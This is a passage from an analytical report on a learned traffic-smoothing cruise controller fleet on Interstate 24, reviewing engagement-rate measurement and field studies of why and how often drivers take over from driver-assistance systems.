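Lee and colleagues' rates are much closer to what is needed because they measure time instead of counting cars. They report that the controllers were engaged 38% "of all times" on 16 November, rising to 78% on the 17th. The phrase does not specify the denominator, but it was probably the time test cars spent travelling west in view of the roadside cameras. The accompanying maps cover only westbound driving.

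The higher figure, 78%, would also be hard to explain if the denominator included whole loops. The planners expected an orange loop to take about 42 minutes, so a driver would have to use the controller for about 33 minutes to reach 78%. That would leave about nine minutes to merge, leave the highway, wait at traffic lights, drive back east and turn around again.

If the denominator was westbound time, the planned switch-offs still lower the result. If merging and preparing to exit took up 10% of each westbound run, for example, the highest possible rate would be 90%, and a measured 78% would mean that drivers used the controller for 87% of the time when they could have. That is high but not surprising for hired drivers who were told to use it.

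Lee and colleagues attribute the increase to greater driver comfort with the automation and more reliable communication of traffic information to the cars. They don't say how they assessed comfort or how much each factor contributed. The interpretation depends on how often communication problems made the controller unavailable. If they prevented it from running for half of Wednesday's westbound time, drivers used it for 76% of the time it was available, almost the same as on Thursday, and their comfort need not have changed. If communication problems hardly affected availability, drivers doubled their use of the controller from Wednesday to Thursday.

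Traffic could also change the engagement rate, even if a driver's attitude and habits stayed the same. For example, a driver might leave the controller on 90% of the time in flowing traffic and 50% of the time in stop-and-go waves. The overall rate would be 82% on a morning when traffic flows for 80% of the drive, and 62% when it flows for only 30%.

The 78% rate still shows that a large group of newly trained drivers could leave a learned controller on through most of a congested commute while it changed the set speed by itself. But the increase from 38% is poor evidence that drivers got used to the controller, because too many other things changed in the same 24 hours.

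### The rate the records could yield

The cars' records should make it possible to calculate engagement as a share of the time the controller was available. The controller would count as available when the car was travelling west, had reached its assigned lane and was not yet preparing to exit, the server permitted control, and the ACC was able to run. A takeover would not end availability, so if a driver braked for a merging truck and then drove manually for three minutes in conditions where the controller could run, those three minutes would still count as available time.

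Suppose a loop takes 42 minutes, of which 20 are westbound. The driver spends 1 minute merging and 1.5 minutes preparing to exit, and a server fault blocks control for another 2.5. That leaves 15 minutes, and the driver uses the controller for 12 of them.

| Denominator | Minutes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Time when control was available | 15 | 80% |
| All westbound time | 20 | 60% |
| The whole loop | 42 | 29% |

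All three figures describe the same drive. Only the 80% is a useful measure of the driver's willingness to use the controller, while the 60% is more relevant to the effect on traffic.

Different patterns of use can also produce the same average. If all drivers drove for the same amount of time, a fleet rate of 78% could mean that every driver used the controller for 78% of the available time, or that 78% of drivers never switched it off and the rest never switched it on. If most drivers sometimes switched it off, the designers might look for situations that the controller handles badly, but if a minority refused to use it, they would need to find out what those drivers objected to. The team could probably tell these cases apart, because staff at the key desk recorded which driver took each car.

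Lee and colleagues planned to publicly release the data from the cars and the cameras, with a companion guide to extracting the information behind their charts. Other researchers could use the data to calculate availability more carefully. They would still need the server's records of which cars could run control, because without them a car that was blocked from running control may look the same as one whose driver chose not to use it.

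### One RAV4 and a hand-written controller

The clearest measurement of smoothing that week comes from a car without a learned policy. On Wednesday between 8 and 9 a.m., Hayat and colleagues tested an explicit controller in a RAV4 on a 9.33-kilometre stretch between exits 66 and 60. An explicit controller is made of formulas, which engineers had derived in this case from a mathematical model of traffic.

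The RAV4 gave its controller the distance and speed of the car ahead and let it command acceleration directly. The controller calculates three accelerations and uses the lowest:

acceleration = min(a_safe, a_target, a_anticipate)

The safety part, a_safe, keeps the car below a speed from which it could still stop if the car ahead braked as hard as possible:

v_safe = √(2b × (h − s₀ + v_lead² / (2b_lead)))

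Here h is the gap, s₀ is a reserve distance, v_lead is the speed of the car ahead, and b and b_lead are the two cars' maximum braking rates. Suppose both cars can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the gap is 40 metres, the reserve is 5 metres and the car ahead is travelling at 10 metres per second. The safe speed is then 25.7 metres per second, or about 57 miles per hour. With a gap like this, the safety part rarely needs to intervene in congested traffic.

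The target part, a_target, brings the car towards a steady speed. Without information from further down the road, it uses the average speed of the car ahead over roughly the length of one wave. It raises this target slightly when the gap is longer than intended, so that the car catches up. When the Speed Planner's target is available, the controller uses that instead, but keeps it within a set proportion of the speed of the car ahead. This should prevent the car from driving much slower than the traffic its driver can see.

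The anticipation part, a_anticipate, reacts when the car ahead changes speed. If the car ahead brakes, the controller calculates the gentlest braking that would still be safe if that car kept slowing to a stop. The controlled car therefore brakes early but less sharply.

#### What the car could not do

The automation in the RAV4 could not engage below 20 miles per hour. This seriously limits a controller meant to smooth stop-and-go traffic, because traffic waves often slow cars below that speed. When that happened, the driver followed the controller's commands manually, with a researcher in the passenger seat.

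The front sensor also lost the car ahead several times during the experiment. Hills, bends, a radar fault or the sensor's limited range can cause this. The controller may then greatly overestimate the gap and set a speed that is much too high. A driver who takes over at that moment is correcting the controller's error, so it would be misleading to log the takeover as distrust.

By the usual definition, the RAV4 was disengaged below 20 miles per hour, even though its driver was still trying to carry out the controller's plan by hand. This resembles run B on the ring road, where a trained driver smoothed traffic by hand. Some of the smoothing on Interstate 24 may therefore have come from an unusually cooperative driver. A commuter whose ACC drops out at 20 miles per hour would probably just follow the car ahead.

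#### How far the effect reached

Hayat and colleagues compared the cars in front of the RAV4 with those behind it. Over 1.4 kilometres, speed variance was 50% lower behind the car than in front. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and oscillations began to reappear at about 600 metres.

A 50% reduction in variance is a 29% reduction in standard deviation, because variance is the square of the standard deviation. In the ring-road results, the standard deviation fell by 50% to 81%. The effect on the highway was clearly smaller by this measure, as one would expect with four lanes and drivers who could move in and out of the gap.

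The comparison with cars ahead is reasonable because they were on the same road on the same morning and the RAV4 had little influence on them. Since waves in dense traffic tend to grow as they travel backwards, the cars behind should have changed speed more than those ahead if the RAV4 had not been there. But the result comes from one car on one morning, and hills, ramps or lane changes may have affected the two groups differently. Repeated runs with the controller on and off would show how often a difference of this size appears by chance.

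Oscillations returned 600 metres behind the RAV4, which gives a rough idea of how many active cars a highway might need. The test cars made up 2.7% to 3.6% of traffic in their lanes, or one in every 28 to 37 vehicles. If each vehicle takes up 20 metres of congested road, the test cars were about 560 to 740 metres apart, close to the 600 metres. At 38% engagement, the average distance between active cars would grow to roughly 1.5 to 1.9 kilometres.

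The RAV4 also had more direct control of its speed and better information about the car ahead, so the comparison does not show that the hand-written controller was better than the learned one.

### What happened to traffic around the fleet

The evidence for the fleet as a whole comes from maps of the entire road. I-24 MOTION, a system of 276 pole-mounted cameras along about four miles of the highway, tracked the passing vehicles. Lee and colleagues divided the road into 200-metre sections and the morning into ten-second steps, then estimated how much fuel all the traffic used per metre in each section and step. Because the cameras could not measure fuel, they based the estimates on each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road. The maps also show where the test cars were and whether their controllers were active.

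Some episodes look encouraging. At about 7 a.m. on Wednesday, two cars with active controllers drove through a wave near the 2.3-kilometre point and weakened it. The wave then grew as four test cars with inactive controllers passed through it near 3 kilometres. Several cars with active controllers weakened it again around 4 kilometres.

At about 8:25 the same morning, fuel use was particularly high between 5.0 and 6.5 kilometres, and every test car in that area had its controller off. On Thursday there were no such clusters of inactive cars and no similarly large areas of high fuel use. Lee and colleagues conclude that the cars may have had some positive effect. They had not expected so few cars to remove all the waves, and some waves are still visible on the maps.

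The road's slope weakens the evidence from the 8:25 episode. The road climbs between kilometres 5 and 6, so vehicles use more fuel there in any traffic, which makes bad traffic there look worse on a fuel map. The slope was the same on Thursday, so it can't explain the difference between the days.

A more basic problem is that engagement may depend on the traffic it is supposed to improve. Drivers in a severe wave see brake lights and other cars changing lanes, and may take over. Inactive controllers and high fuel use would then appear together even if the controllers had no effect on traffic. Likewise, Wednesday's wave may have grown because four controllers were off, or the drivers may have switched them off because it was growing.

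Researchers also had no matching morning without the test. They can compare the maps with traffic from other days, but the number of vehicles, the weather and breakdowns vary. The difference between Wednesday and Thursday could reflect higher engagement, better software or easier traffic.

Researchers could run a better experiment by using the server's whitelist to allow control during some randomly chosen periods and block it during others. They would then compare traffic in the two sets of periods, counting drivers who declined to use the controller when it was available as part of the permitted group. The difference would measure the benefit of offering the controller to these drivers, after any loss from takeovers.

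Such a comparison would need many more mornings. Nice and colleagues regard the short deployment as a limitation and suggest running a similar fleet for months or years. The cars would need better security because researchers would have less physical access to them. They would also need more robust software because they could not rely on a regular wireless connection. The system would also have to protect drivers' privacy, perhaps by never recording sensitive data.

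## Why and how often drivers take over from driver-assistance systems

The drivers on Interstate 24 were hired to use a smoothing controller for a few mornings. Far more evidence comes from people using driver assistance in production cars, although almost none of these systems smooth traffic and most do not use RL. Ordinary ACC rarely leaves the long gaps that a smoothing controller does.

Many of the studies cover partial automation, which controls both speed and steering while the driver must supervise. It is Level 2 on the scale of driving automation, and ACC alone is Level 1. Some takeovers from partial automation concern steering, which a smoothing controller leaves to the driver anyway.

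### How much driving people hand over

*Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018), a study for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, followed 120 drivers near Washington, D.C., for four weeks each. The researchers lent them ten cars, two each from Audi, Infiniti, Mercedes, Tesla and Volvo. At 40 miles per hour or faster, drivers had both speed and steering control on for 43% of the distance, one of the two for 31%, and neither for 26%. The researchers treated the systems as available whenever the car was going fast enough. They could not check all 163,226 of these miles for lane markings, so drivers probably used both features for somewhat more than 43% of the distance over which both were available.

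The odds of drivers using the features were 47% lower in rain than in clear weather, and 18% lower when other traffic restricted their movement than in freer traffic. A driver who would otherwise have the features on 60% of the time would have them on about 44% of the time in rain and 55% in restricted traffic. The traffic effect is small, but it lowers use when the road is busy, which is the only time wave smoothing is useful.

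Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, varied the traffic in a driving simulator. Twenty-nine people each made six drives on an eight-minute route through a small town and along a highway, and could turn ACC on or off whenever they liked. In light traffic, they had it on for about 52% of the time the car was moving. With more than twice as many vehicles and three zones of roadworks, the share fell to about 42%. Drivers turned ACC on about as often in both conditions, so they must have used it for shorter periods in the heavier traffic.

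The roadworks may have mattered more than the traffic. When the researchers added the vehicles without the roadworks, ACC use stayed at about 50%, though this did not differ significantly from either of the other figures. Drivers had to reduce the set speed themselves for the lower limit in the roadworks. The simulator's brake pedal also had no effect while ACC was on, which gave drivers a good reason to switch it off before a difficult stretch.

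For Tesla's Autopilot, a partial-automation system, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a 2019 study at MIT, gives a share of 34.8% of all miles. That is close to the NHTSA figure once the denominator is the same:

| Study | System | Share with automation on | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | Speed and steering control, five makes | 43% | Miles at 40 mph or faster |
| Russell and colleagues | Speed and steering control, five makes | 32% | All miles |
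| *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* | Autopilot | 35% | All miles |
| Halin and colleagues | ACC in a simulator, light traffic | 52% | Time in motion, town and highway |
| Halin and colleagues | ACC in a simulator, heavier traffic and roadworks | 42% | Time in motion, town and highway |

These drivers were not told to keep the system on, unlike the hired drivers on Interstate 24, whose use of it reached 78% on their better day.

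### How often control changes hands

The MIT researchers examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements. *MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the technology site Slashdot, gives the total distance as 323,384 miles. The 34.8% driven on Autopilot would be about 112,500 miles, or about six miles per disengagement if the researchers examined them all. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier estimate of one voluntary takeover every four miles.

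*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) found a much higher rate among 17 Porsche employees, each commuting for a week. Their cars had an extended form of ACC that also slows for speed limits, curves and roundabouts. The drivers intervened 3,335 times in 4,334 kilometres, once every 1.7 minutes or 0.8 miles. But the commutes were mostly on rural roads, with only 14% of the distance on freeways, and about a fifth of the interventions were changes to the set speed, which leave the automation in control.

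*Driver behavior and the use of automation in real-world driving* (Gershon et al., 2021) studied 14 drivers of Cadillacs with Super Cruise, which allows hands-free driving on compatible highways. The drivers made an average of 9.98 transfers of control per drive, which includes takeovers, transfers to the car, and switches between adaptive cruise control (ACC) alone and the full system. Gershon had expected people to turn the system on when it became available and off when they left the highway, she said in *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (Dalgaard, 2021).

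Schwager and colleagues conclude that drivers initiate most disengagements of driver-assistance systems, based on Gershon's study and on *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020). A later paper, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, uses 290 disengagements that drivers initiated on highways, none of them in a critical situation.

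Fourteen drivers each had a car with Super Cruise for a month and drove a total of 5,514 miles with it on. The system disengaged by itself 265 times, or about once every 21 miles.

Detailed recordings do not always show whether the driver or the system ended the automation. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 308 disengagements that occurred within three seconds of a car starting to close on the one ahead. Drivers used the brake first in 209, the steering wheel in 18 and the accelerator in 15. In another 54 the only recorded input came earlier, and 12 had no recorded input. For those 12, the system may have dropped out, or the driver may have pressed the cancel button, which leaves no trace on the pedals or wheel.

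### Takeovers for turns, lane changes and red lights

Wang and Zhou collected 20-second clips of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each clip includes road video and readings from the car. The clips show what drivers were doing at the time, but they can't be used to calculate a rate per mile because they cover only the moments around takeovers.

In about 60% of the clips, the driver was carrying out a manoeuvre or stopping for a signal or sign. Turns made up 25% of all takeovers, stops at red lights, stop signs and the like 19%, and lane changes or merges 16%. In another 38%, the car continued in its lane or behind another vehicle, and 2% were unusual or unclear. These shares are approximate, because when team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the first labels, their labels matched the original ones 79% of the time.

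A driver who brakes for a red light that the system cannot detect is using the system correctly. So is a driver who switches it off before an exit, as participants in the simulator study reported doing. Designers can learn from these takeovers what the system can't do, but the takeovers would happen even if it drove more comfortably.

### Speed, gaps and late braking

The 38% in which nothing visible changed are more relevant to smoothing controllers, but the driver's motive is rarely clear from video alone. Schwager and colleagues therefore had drivers record a voice note on a phone in the car after each intervention, saying what they had done, why, and what they had wanted instead. The table weights each driver equally so that people with long commutes do not dominate.

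| Reason for the intervention | Share |
|---|---|
| Preferred a different speed on a straight road | 25.6% |
| Preferred a different speed for a curve, turn or roundabout | 14.4% |
| Wanted to speed up or slow down at a different point for a new limit | 10.0% |
| Wanted stronger acceleration | 2.3% |
| Disliked how the car followed the one ahead | 1.1% |
| Traffic situation outside the system's design | 27.7% |
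| Wrong information from sensors, signs or the map | 12.3% |
| Accidental, unknown or other | 6.0% |

More than half of the interventions were therefore matters of preference. On straight roads, drivers mostly wanted to go faster. They raised the set speed in 64% of these cases, usually to slightly above the limit, and pressed the accelerator in another 21%. If drivers find a system that obeys the speed limit too slow, they may well override a controller that sometimes drives more slowly than the traffic they can see.

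Complaints about following distance were rare. The most common was that the car was "too sluggish" in stop-and-go traffic, especially at traffic lights, so the driver pressed the accelerator to close the gap. But drivers who wanted to be closer could instead have shortened the gap setting, and Schwager and colleagues did not analyse changes to it. The small share of complaints is also weak evidence about how drivers would react to traffic smoothing, because no one in the study had to leave a gap of 100 metres.

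In a simulator experiment by Zhong and colleagues, drivers could earn a cash bonus for finishing a three-minute drive on time, which probably made them less patient. They took over 34 times in 48 automated drives, 19 times when the system drove cautiously and 15 times when it drove aggressively. That difference is too small to show that caution caused more takeovers. Many takeovers came 30 to 50 seconds into the drive, when traffic was recovering from a slowdown, which is when a smoothing controller holds the car back.

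Wang and Zhou measured late braking by comparing the automation with a human driver. They use a quantity called looming:

looming = closing speed / gap

Looming rises when the car approaches the one ahead faster or has less room left. The researchers fitted a formula to how people braked after taking over, then used it to estimate how a person would have braked in the second before the takeover. If looming is higher in the automated car than it would have been with that estimated braking, the car has braked less than a person typically would.

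Drivers seem to react to a car that brakes later than they would, as well as to danger itself. Suppose a car is 45 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second, when a typical driver would have reduced the closing speed to 4.5. Looming, the closing speed divided by the distance, is then 0.111 per second instead of 0.100, an excess of about 0.01. In the data, each extra 0.01 goes with roughly 20% higher odds that the automation disengages in the next quarter of a second, even after allowing for how urgent the situation already is. The effect is modest and adds little to the model's ability to predict takeovers.

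### Danger, cut-ins and other people

Real emergencies account for very few takeovers. Russell and colleagues recorded one crash and 12 near-crashes in about 70,000 miles with both features on, or one event every 5,400 miles. The crash was a low-speed collision with a toll gate, and nine of the near-crashes involved hard braking behind another car. If drivers of these cars took over as often as the Autopilot drivers, about one takeover in 900 coincided with such an event. Takeovers prompted by perceived danger must be more common than that, because a driver who brakes in time prevents the near-crash.

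A larger share of takeovers counts as dangerous under a wider definition. Wang and Zhou screened 5,781 takeovers, leaving out planned manoeuvres and cars that were almost stationary. They reviewed 749 (about 13%) that had at least one warning sign, such as very hard braking or less than two seconds to a collision at the current closing speed. However, some of the warning signs pick out the most extreme 2% of cases, so they would flag some takeovers in any collection.

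In 43% of the 749 cases, the car was closing rapidly on the one ahead. In almost a third of these cases, the system's record of the car ahead did not match the video, because the car was missing, appeared late or was in the wrong place. Drivers who brake then may be correcting a real error, although Wang and Zhou could not trace the mismatches to a particular component.

Another vehicle cut in suddenly in 11% of the 749 cases, so cut-ins accompany some of the more serious takeovers. This figure does not measure how often drivers speed up to close a gap before another vehicle can enter it. That might be the more common response to a smoothing controller, but it would look uneventful on video.

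Other people can also lead a driver to switch off the system. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), which interviewed 103 Tesla users, the reasons given include pressure from passengers and other road users. A later paper from these interviews, *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, sorts the reasons into 35 kinds. Seventeen concern how the driver sees the automation and three concern how the driver sees other people, but these counts don't measure how often each kind leads to a takeover, and a single kind could cause most of them. The interviewees were also 91% male, and nearly a third were engineers. None of the naturalistic studies measured pressure from drivers behind, so its share of takeovers is unknown. That share could well be larger for a car that leaves a long gap in a busy lane.

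### Leaving the system off

Before the simulator test in the study by Halin and colleagues, 31% of the participants said they did not regularly use features such as cruise control. They disliked them, wanted full control, saw no need for them or forgot to turn them on. Most of these people still tried adaptive cruise control in the simulator, and drivers left it off in only six of the 174 drives, so the experiment is a poor guide to how many would use it in their own cars.

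The rate of takeovers per mile of automated driving leaves out drivers who never turn the system on. A driver who leaves it off all month records no takeovers, just like one who leaves it on without interruption. For traffic smoothing, the driver who leaves it off matters more than one who takes over ten times a day and hands control back within seconds.

### Cars whose driving is itself learned

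The closest consumer equivalent to a learned controller is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that also handles city streets. According to Fortune (January 2025), Tesla replaced FSD's hand-written rules with a single neural network, first for city driving and then, at the end of September 2024, for highways. The network learned the whole driving task, but it did not learn to smooth traffic. The 103 interviews took place before Tesla switched to the neural network.

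Some owners use FSD for nearly all their driving. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) interviewed 17 FSD users between March and July 2024, and several put their usage at 90% or more. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes similar habits. These figures are far above the 35% for Autopilot, but they come from enthusiasts and have a different denominator. A trip can count as an FSD trip even if the driver took over five times.

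Most public figures on takeovers from Tesla's FSD come from the FSD Community Tracker, a website where owners log their own. Fortune (July 2025) reported that the site showed a critical disengagement about every 340 miles, and that Elon Musk refuses to share Tesla's internal data. The tracker counts a disengagement as critical if it prevents something unsafe, such as running a red light. Taking over because the car is in the wrong lane, or to show courtesy to another driver, counts as non-critical, and lightly tapping the accelerator to hurry the car along doesn't count as a disengagement. The 340-mile figure therefore leaves out most of the takeovers that would matter for a smoothing controller.

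The reported distance between critical disengagements is also unstable. Roth's *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* says it appeared to rise twentyfold with version 14.1 of the software, then fell almost back to its old level with version 14.2. The software may have changed a great deal, but so may the owners who installed each version first, the roads they drove and what they considered critical. Because these events are rare, a few careful drivers can shift the average. Electrek reported complaints about version 14 braking abruptly and driving much too fast, which could prompt many takeovers without adding to the count of critical disengagements.

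Wang and Zhou's collection of clips is better evidence because the takeovers were logged automatically. In about a third of the clips, the car was running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system built around a neural network. But Wang and Zhou do not report the reasons for takeovers separately for openpilot and the manufacturers' own systems, so it is still unclear whether people take over from learned driving systems for different reasons.

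### How many takeovers show distrust

A takeover doesn't necessarily mean that the driver distrusts the system, although engineers often treat it as a sign of distrust. In a survey of people who use partial automation, *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, 76% said they disengage it when they do not trust it, and 68% said they do so when driving is fun. The 76% figure shows that distrust leads to takeovers, but not that most takeovers come from it. For example, a driver who took over 200 times in a month, including all five times the car did something alarming, would agree with the survey statement about distrust, even though only 2.5% of the takeovers came from it.

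The reasons drivers gave at Porsche suggest something similar. The 12% of interventions made because of wrong information are the most likely to reflect distrust, since the system had made a mistake. The 28% in situations the system wasn't designed for mostly show that drivers understood its limits. The 54% that reflect personal preference are harder to classify, because a driver who wants to take a roundabout faster may be quite sure that the car would get round it safely.

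These preferences still matter, because drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied with the system. The rank correlation between satisfaction and interventions per minute was −0.60, where −1 would mean that satisfaction always fell as interventions rose. The correlation was −0.53 for interventions in situations the system was designed to handle and −0.32, which was not statistically significant, for those in other situations. Schwager and colleagues suggest that drivers forgive a system for failing at things it was never built to do. With only 17 drivers, the difference between the last two correlations could easily be due to chance. Dissatisfaction may also make drivers intervene more readily.

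What drivers do after a takeover would be a better test of their confidence in the system. A driver who presses the accelerator for three seconds and then lets the system carry on has corrected it, while one who leaves it off for the rest of the trip may have lost confidence in it. The study of Porsche drivers can't show this difference, because the researchers had told them to hand control back after every takeover.

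Routine takeovers probably make up a smaller share of all takeovers on a congested highway than in everyday driving. Excluding turns and stops for signals, 69% of the takeovers in Wang and Zhou's collection happened while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle, and 28% were lane changes or merges. A driver on Interstate 24 who takes over between the entrance and the exit is therefore more likely to be objecting to something the car did, and the most likely objection is that the car was too slow.

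## How use and comfort change over weeks and months

A driver who finds the car too slow in the first week may be used to it by the sixth, or may have stopped turning the system on. Several research groups have studied such changes by lending people cars with driver assistance and following the drivers for a month or longer. Most of the evidence is on partial automation, and some is on ordinary ACC. None of these studies tested a learned traffic-smoothing controller.

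During such a loan, drivers may change how much they use the system, how much they say they trust it, and how closely they watch the road while it is on. One of these can change without the others. Suppose a commuter has the system on for 70% of her highway driving in both January and March. In January she rates her trust at 3 out of 5 and keeps her phone in her bag, but by March she rates it at 4 and answers messages in slow traffic. Her engagement rate would not show either change.

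### Steady use among commuters in Utah

The longest of these loans lasted six to eight weeks. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation*, lent 30 people a Tesla, Volvo, Nissan or Cadillac with partial automation. None had used partial automation before, and all spent at least 40 minutes a day commuting on a highway. The researchers asked them to use the automation as often as they felt comfortable.

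Each driver had to leave the automation off on one randomly chosen day a week. The researchers compared video from that day with video from another day in the same week, with similar weather, when the driver could choose whether to use it. They analysed only the highway part of each commute.

On the free days, drivers had the automation on for 124 of 161 hours, or 77% of the time. Individual drivers ranged from 25% to 99%. Neither the average nor the time drivers took to turn the automation back on changed significantly over the weeks. Strayer and colleagues compare this with Stapel and colleagues (2022), who found highway use of 57% to 63% with no decline over 12 weeks.

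Any early growth in use may have happened before the first commute, because each driver had already had an hour and a half of training and a test session of about five hours, part of it spent driving with the automation on. Use was probably also higher than it would be among ordinary owners, because the researchers had encouraged it.

### Falling use in a Volvo

Use went down in Massachusetts. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) followed ten volunteers who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had ordinary ACC and Pilot Assist, which adds steering. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data from these ten drivers (group A) together with two later groups, B and C, for a total of 29 drivers. All of them were told to drive the car as they would their own.

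The researchers compared the first two weeks with the last two, counting only driving above 25 miles per hour on limited-access highways, which have ramps instead of junctions. The shares below are calculated from the hours they report.

| Group | ACC alone, weeks 1–2 | ACC alone, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12% | 6% | 8% | 6% |
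| B (10 drivers) | 7% | 8% | 13% | 6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 18% | 25% | 44% | 24% |
| All | 14% | 17% | 28% | 16% |

The two systems together accounted for 42% of driving time in the first fortnight and 33% in the second. The researchers' statistical model, which allows for differences between drivers, gives a smaller decline, with the odds of using either system 10% lower in the second fortnight.

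Most of the decline was in Pilot Assist. Drivers in group C used ACC alone for a larger share of the time in the second fortnight, the only clear increase in use in these studies. They may have tired of the automated steering while still liking the speed control. That would be mildly encouraging for smoothing controllers, which leave the steering to the driver. But the increase comes from nine people, and the researchers did not test whether it could be due to chance.

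The difference between the groups is much larger than the change over time. In the first fortnight, group C used one of the systems 62% of the time, compared with 20% in each of the other groups. Before the loan, a researcher had shown group C how to use the systems and stressed their benefits, while groups A and B had heard mostly about where the systems work and where they don't. But group C also had newer software, and the researchers had recruited its members using a different rule, based on weekly highway mileage. Any of these could explain the difference.

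### Trust rose while use stayed level

The Utah drivers also answered a short survey at the start of the loan, at the end and twice in between. Twenty of the 30 completed all four surveys. The table shows their average answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means the most trust, the most usefulness or complete agreement.

| Question or statement | Start | End | Significant trend? |
|---|---|---|---|
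| How much do you trust the systems? | 3.25 | 3.75 | Yes |
| How useful are they to you? | 3.55 | 4.10 | Yes |
| They reduce the stress of driving | 2.85 | 3.50 | Yes |
| I do more things unrelated to driving when they are on | 2.60 | 3.25 | Yes |
| I'm not comfortable using them without monitoring them closely | 3.70 | 3.30 | Yes |
| I'm surprised by how often they malfunction or shut off | 3.15 | 2.95 | No |
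| I use them as much as possible | 3.95 | 4.10 | No |

Drivers' trust rose by half a point, but their use of the automation stayed level, both in their own reports and on the video. One explanation is that most drivers already used it wherever they thought it suitable, so trusting it more gave them few new occasions to turn it on.

Comfort may be a better guide than trust to whether people leave a system on. At the end of the study, Strayer and colleagues asked the drivers whether they would use such systems as much as possible in future. Agreement correlated strongly with finding that the automation reduced stress (0.74) and negatively with feeling anxious while it was on (−0.75). Its correlation with trust measured before the study was only 0.35 and not statistically significant. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the drivers reported their stress and their intentions on the same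 day but had rated their trust at least six weeks earlier. The distinction still matters for a smoothing controller, because a driver may be confident that the car won't hit anything and yet be irritated by the way it hangs back.

Trust can also fall. Strayer and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues (2021) in which passengers rated automated systems as less trustworthy, safe and usable after the systems had failed on the road. A passenger can't correct a failure, so the effect may be different for a driver, who can brake. In Utah, average trust rose even though drivers were about as surprised by malfunctions at the end as at the start. But average trust can rise while a few people lose confidence after a fright, and they would be the most likely to switch the system off permanently.

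### Attention over the same weeks

In the Volvo study, researchers used video to measure the share of driving time that drivers spent on other tasks that needed their eyes and hands, such as holding a phone, adjusting the car's screen, eating or grooming. The table gives this share for the first and second fortnights.

| Group | Driving manually | ACC alone | Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% → 16.8% | 7.6% → 9.8% | 5.7% → 18.8% |
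| B | 12.8% → 9.6% | 14.7% → 16.3% | 7.4% → 24.7% |
| C | 15.2% → 18.7% | 18.7% → 17.9% | 31.8% → 33.7% |

Distraction more than tripled in groups A and B while Pilot Assist was on. In group C, it was already high in the first two weeks and stayed high. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some people adapt to partial automation almost immediately, while others take a couple of weeks.

Some of these percentages are based on very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the second fortnight, so 24.7% is about nine minutes, almost all of it spent eating, drinking or grooming. A single long meal could account for much of the increase.

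The same problem affects the trial's best-known result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research organisation that ran the trial with MIT, announced it in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). After correcting errors in how staff had coded the video, IIHS said drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning. The 2024 reanalysis gives a ratio of 17 for a different comparison, between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the second fortnight. The odds were about 9.5 times as high as in the drivers' own first fortnight. Group A had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of roughly one hour of Pilot Assist, just under four minutes. The direction of the change is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

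Changes with ACC alone were smaller, with a rise of about two percentage points in groups A and B and a fall of one in group C. However, in *Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control*, Reagan and colleagues (2022) found that their ten volunteers were more likely to use electronics or take both hands off the wheel in the second fortnight, and that the increase was greater when ACC was on. A driver who still has to steer has a constant reason to look at the road, so attention probably drifts less with a smoothing controller than with partial automation, though these two small studies don't settle the matter.

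#### How Tesla drivers learned to handle the reminders

When a car monitors its driver, the driver also has to learn how the monitoring works. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, lent a Tesla Model 3 for a month to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation. When Autopilot detected no turning force on the steering wheel, it first displayed a silent message and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, it usually added beeps, and finally it slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

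| Week | Silent reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Silent reminders became 26% more frequent, while alerts that went beyond the silent stage fell by almost two-thirds. Drivers had apparently learned how long they could keep their hands off the wheel before the alerts escalated. By the fourth week, they also took their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert ended. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the last column is weak evidence about the other 13 drivers.

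The silent reminders are a rough measure of attention because the sensor detects force, not touch. In about half of the cases where the video was clear enough to tell, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel when the reminder began. But the video also suggests that drivers became less attentive over time. Around silent reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth, and drivers looked away from the road more. Mueller and colleagues examined only the moments around alerts, so they couldn't say how attention changed over whole trips.

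Warnings also became more frequent in Utah. Some drivers there received more than one a minute and treated them as a nuisance they could silence with a light push on the wheel.

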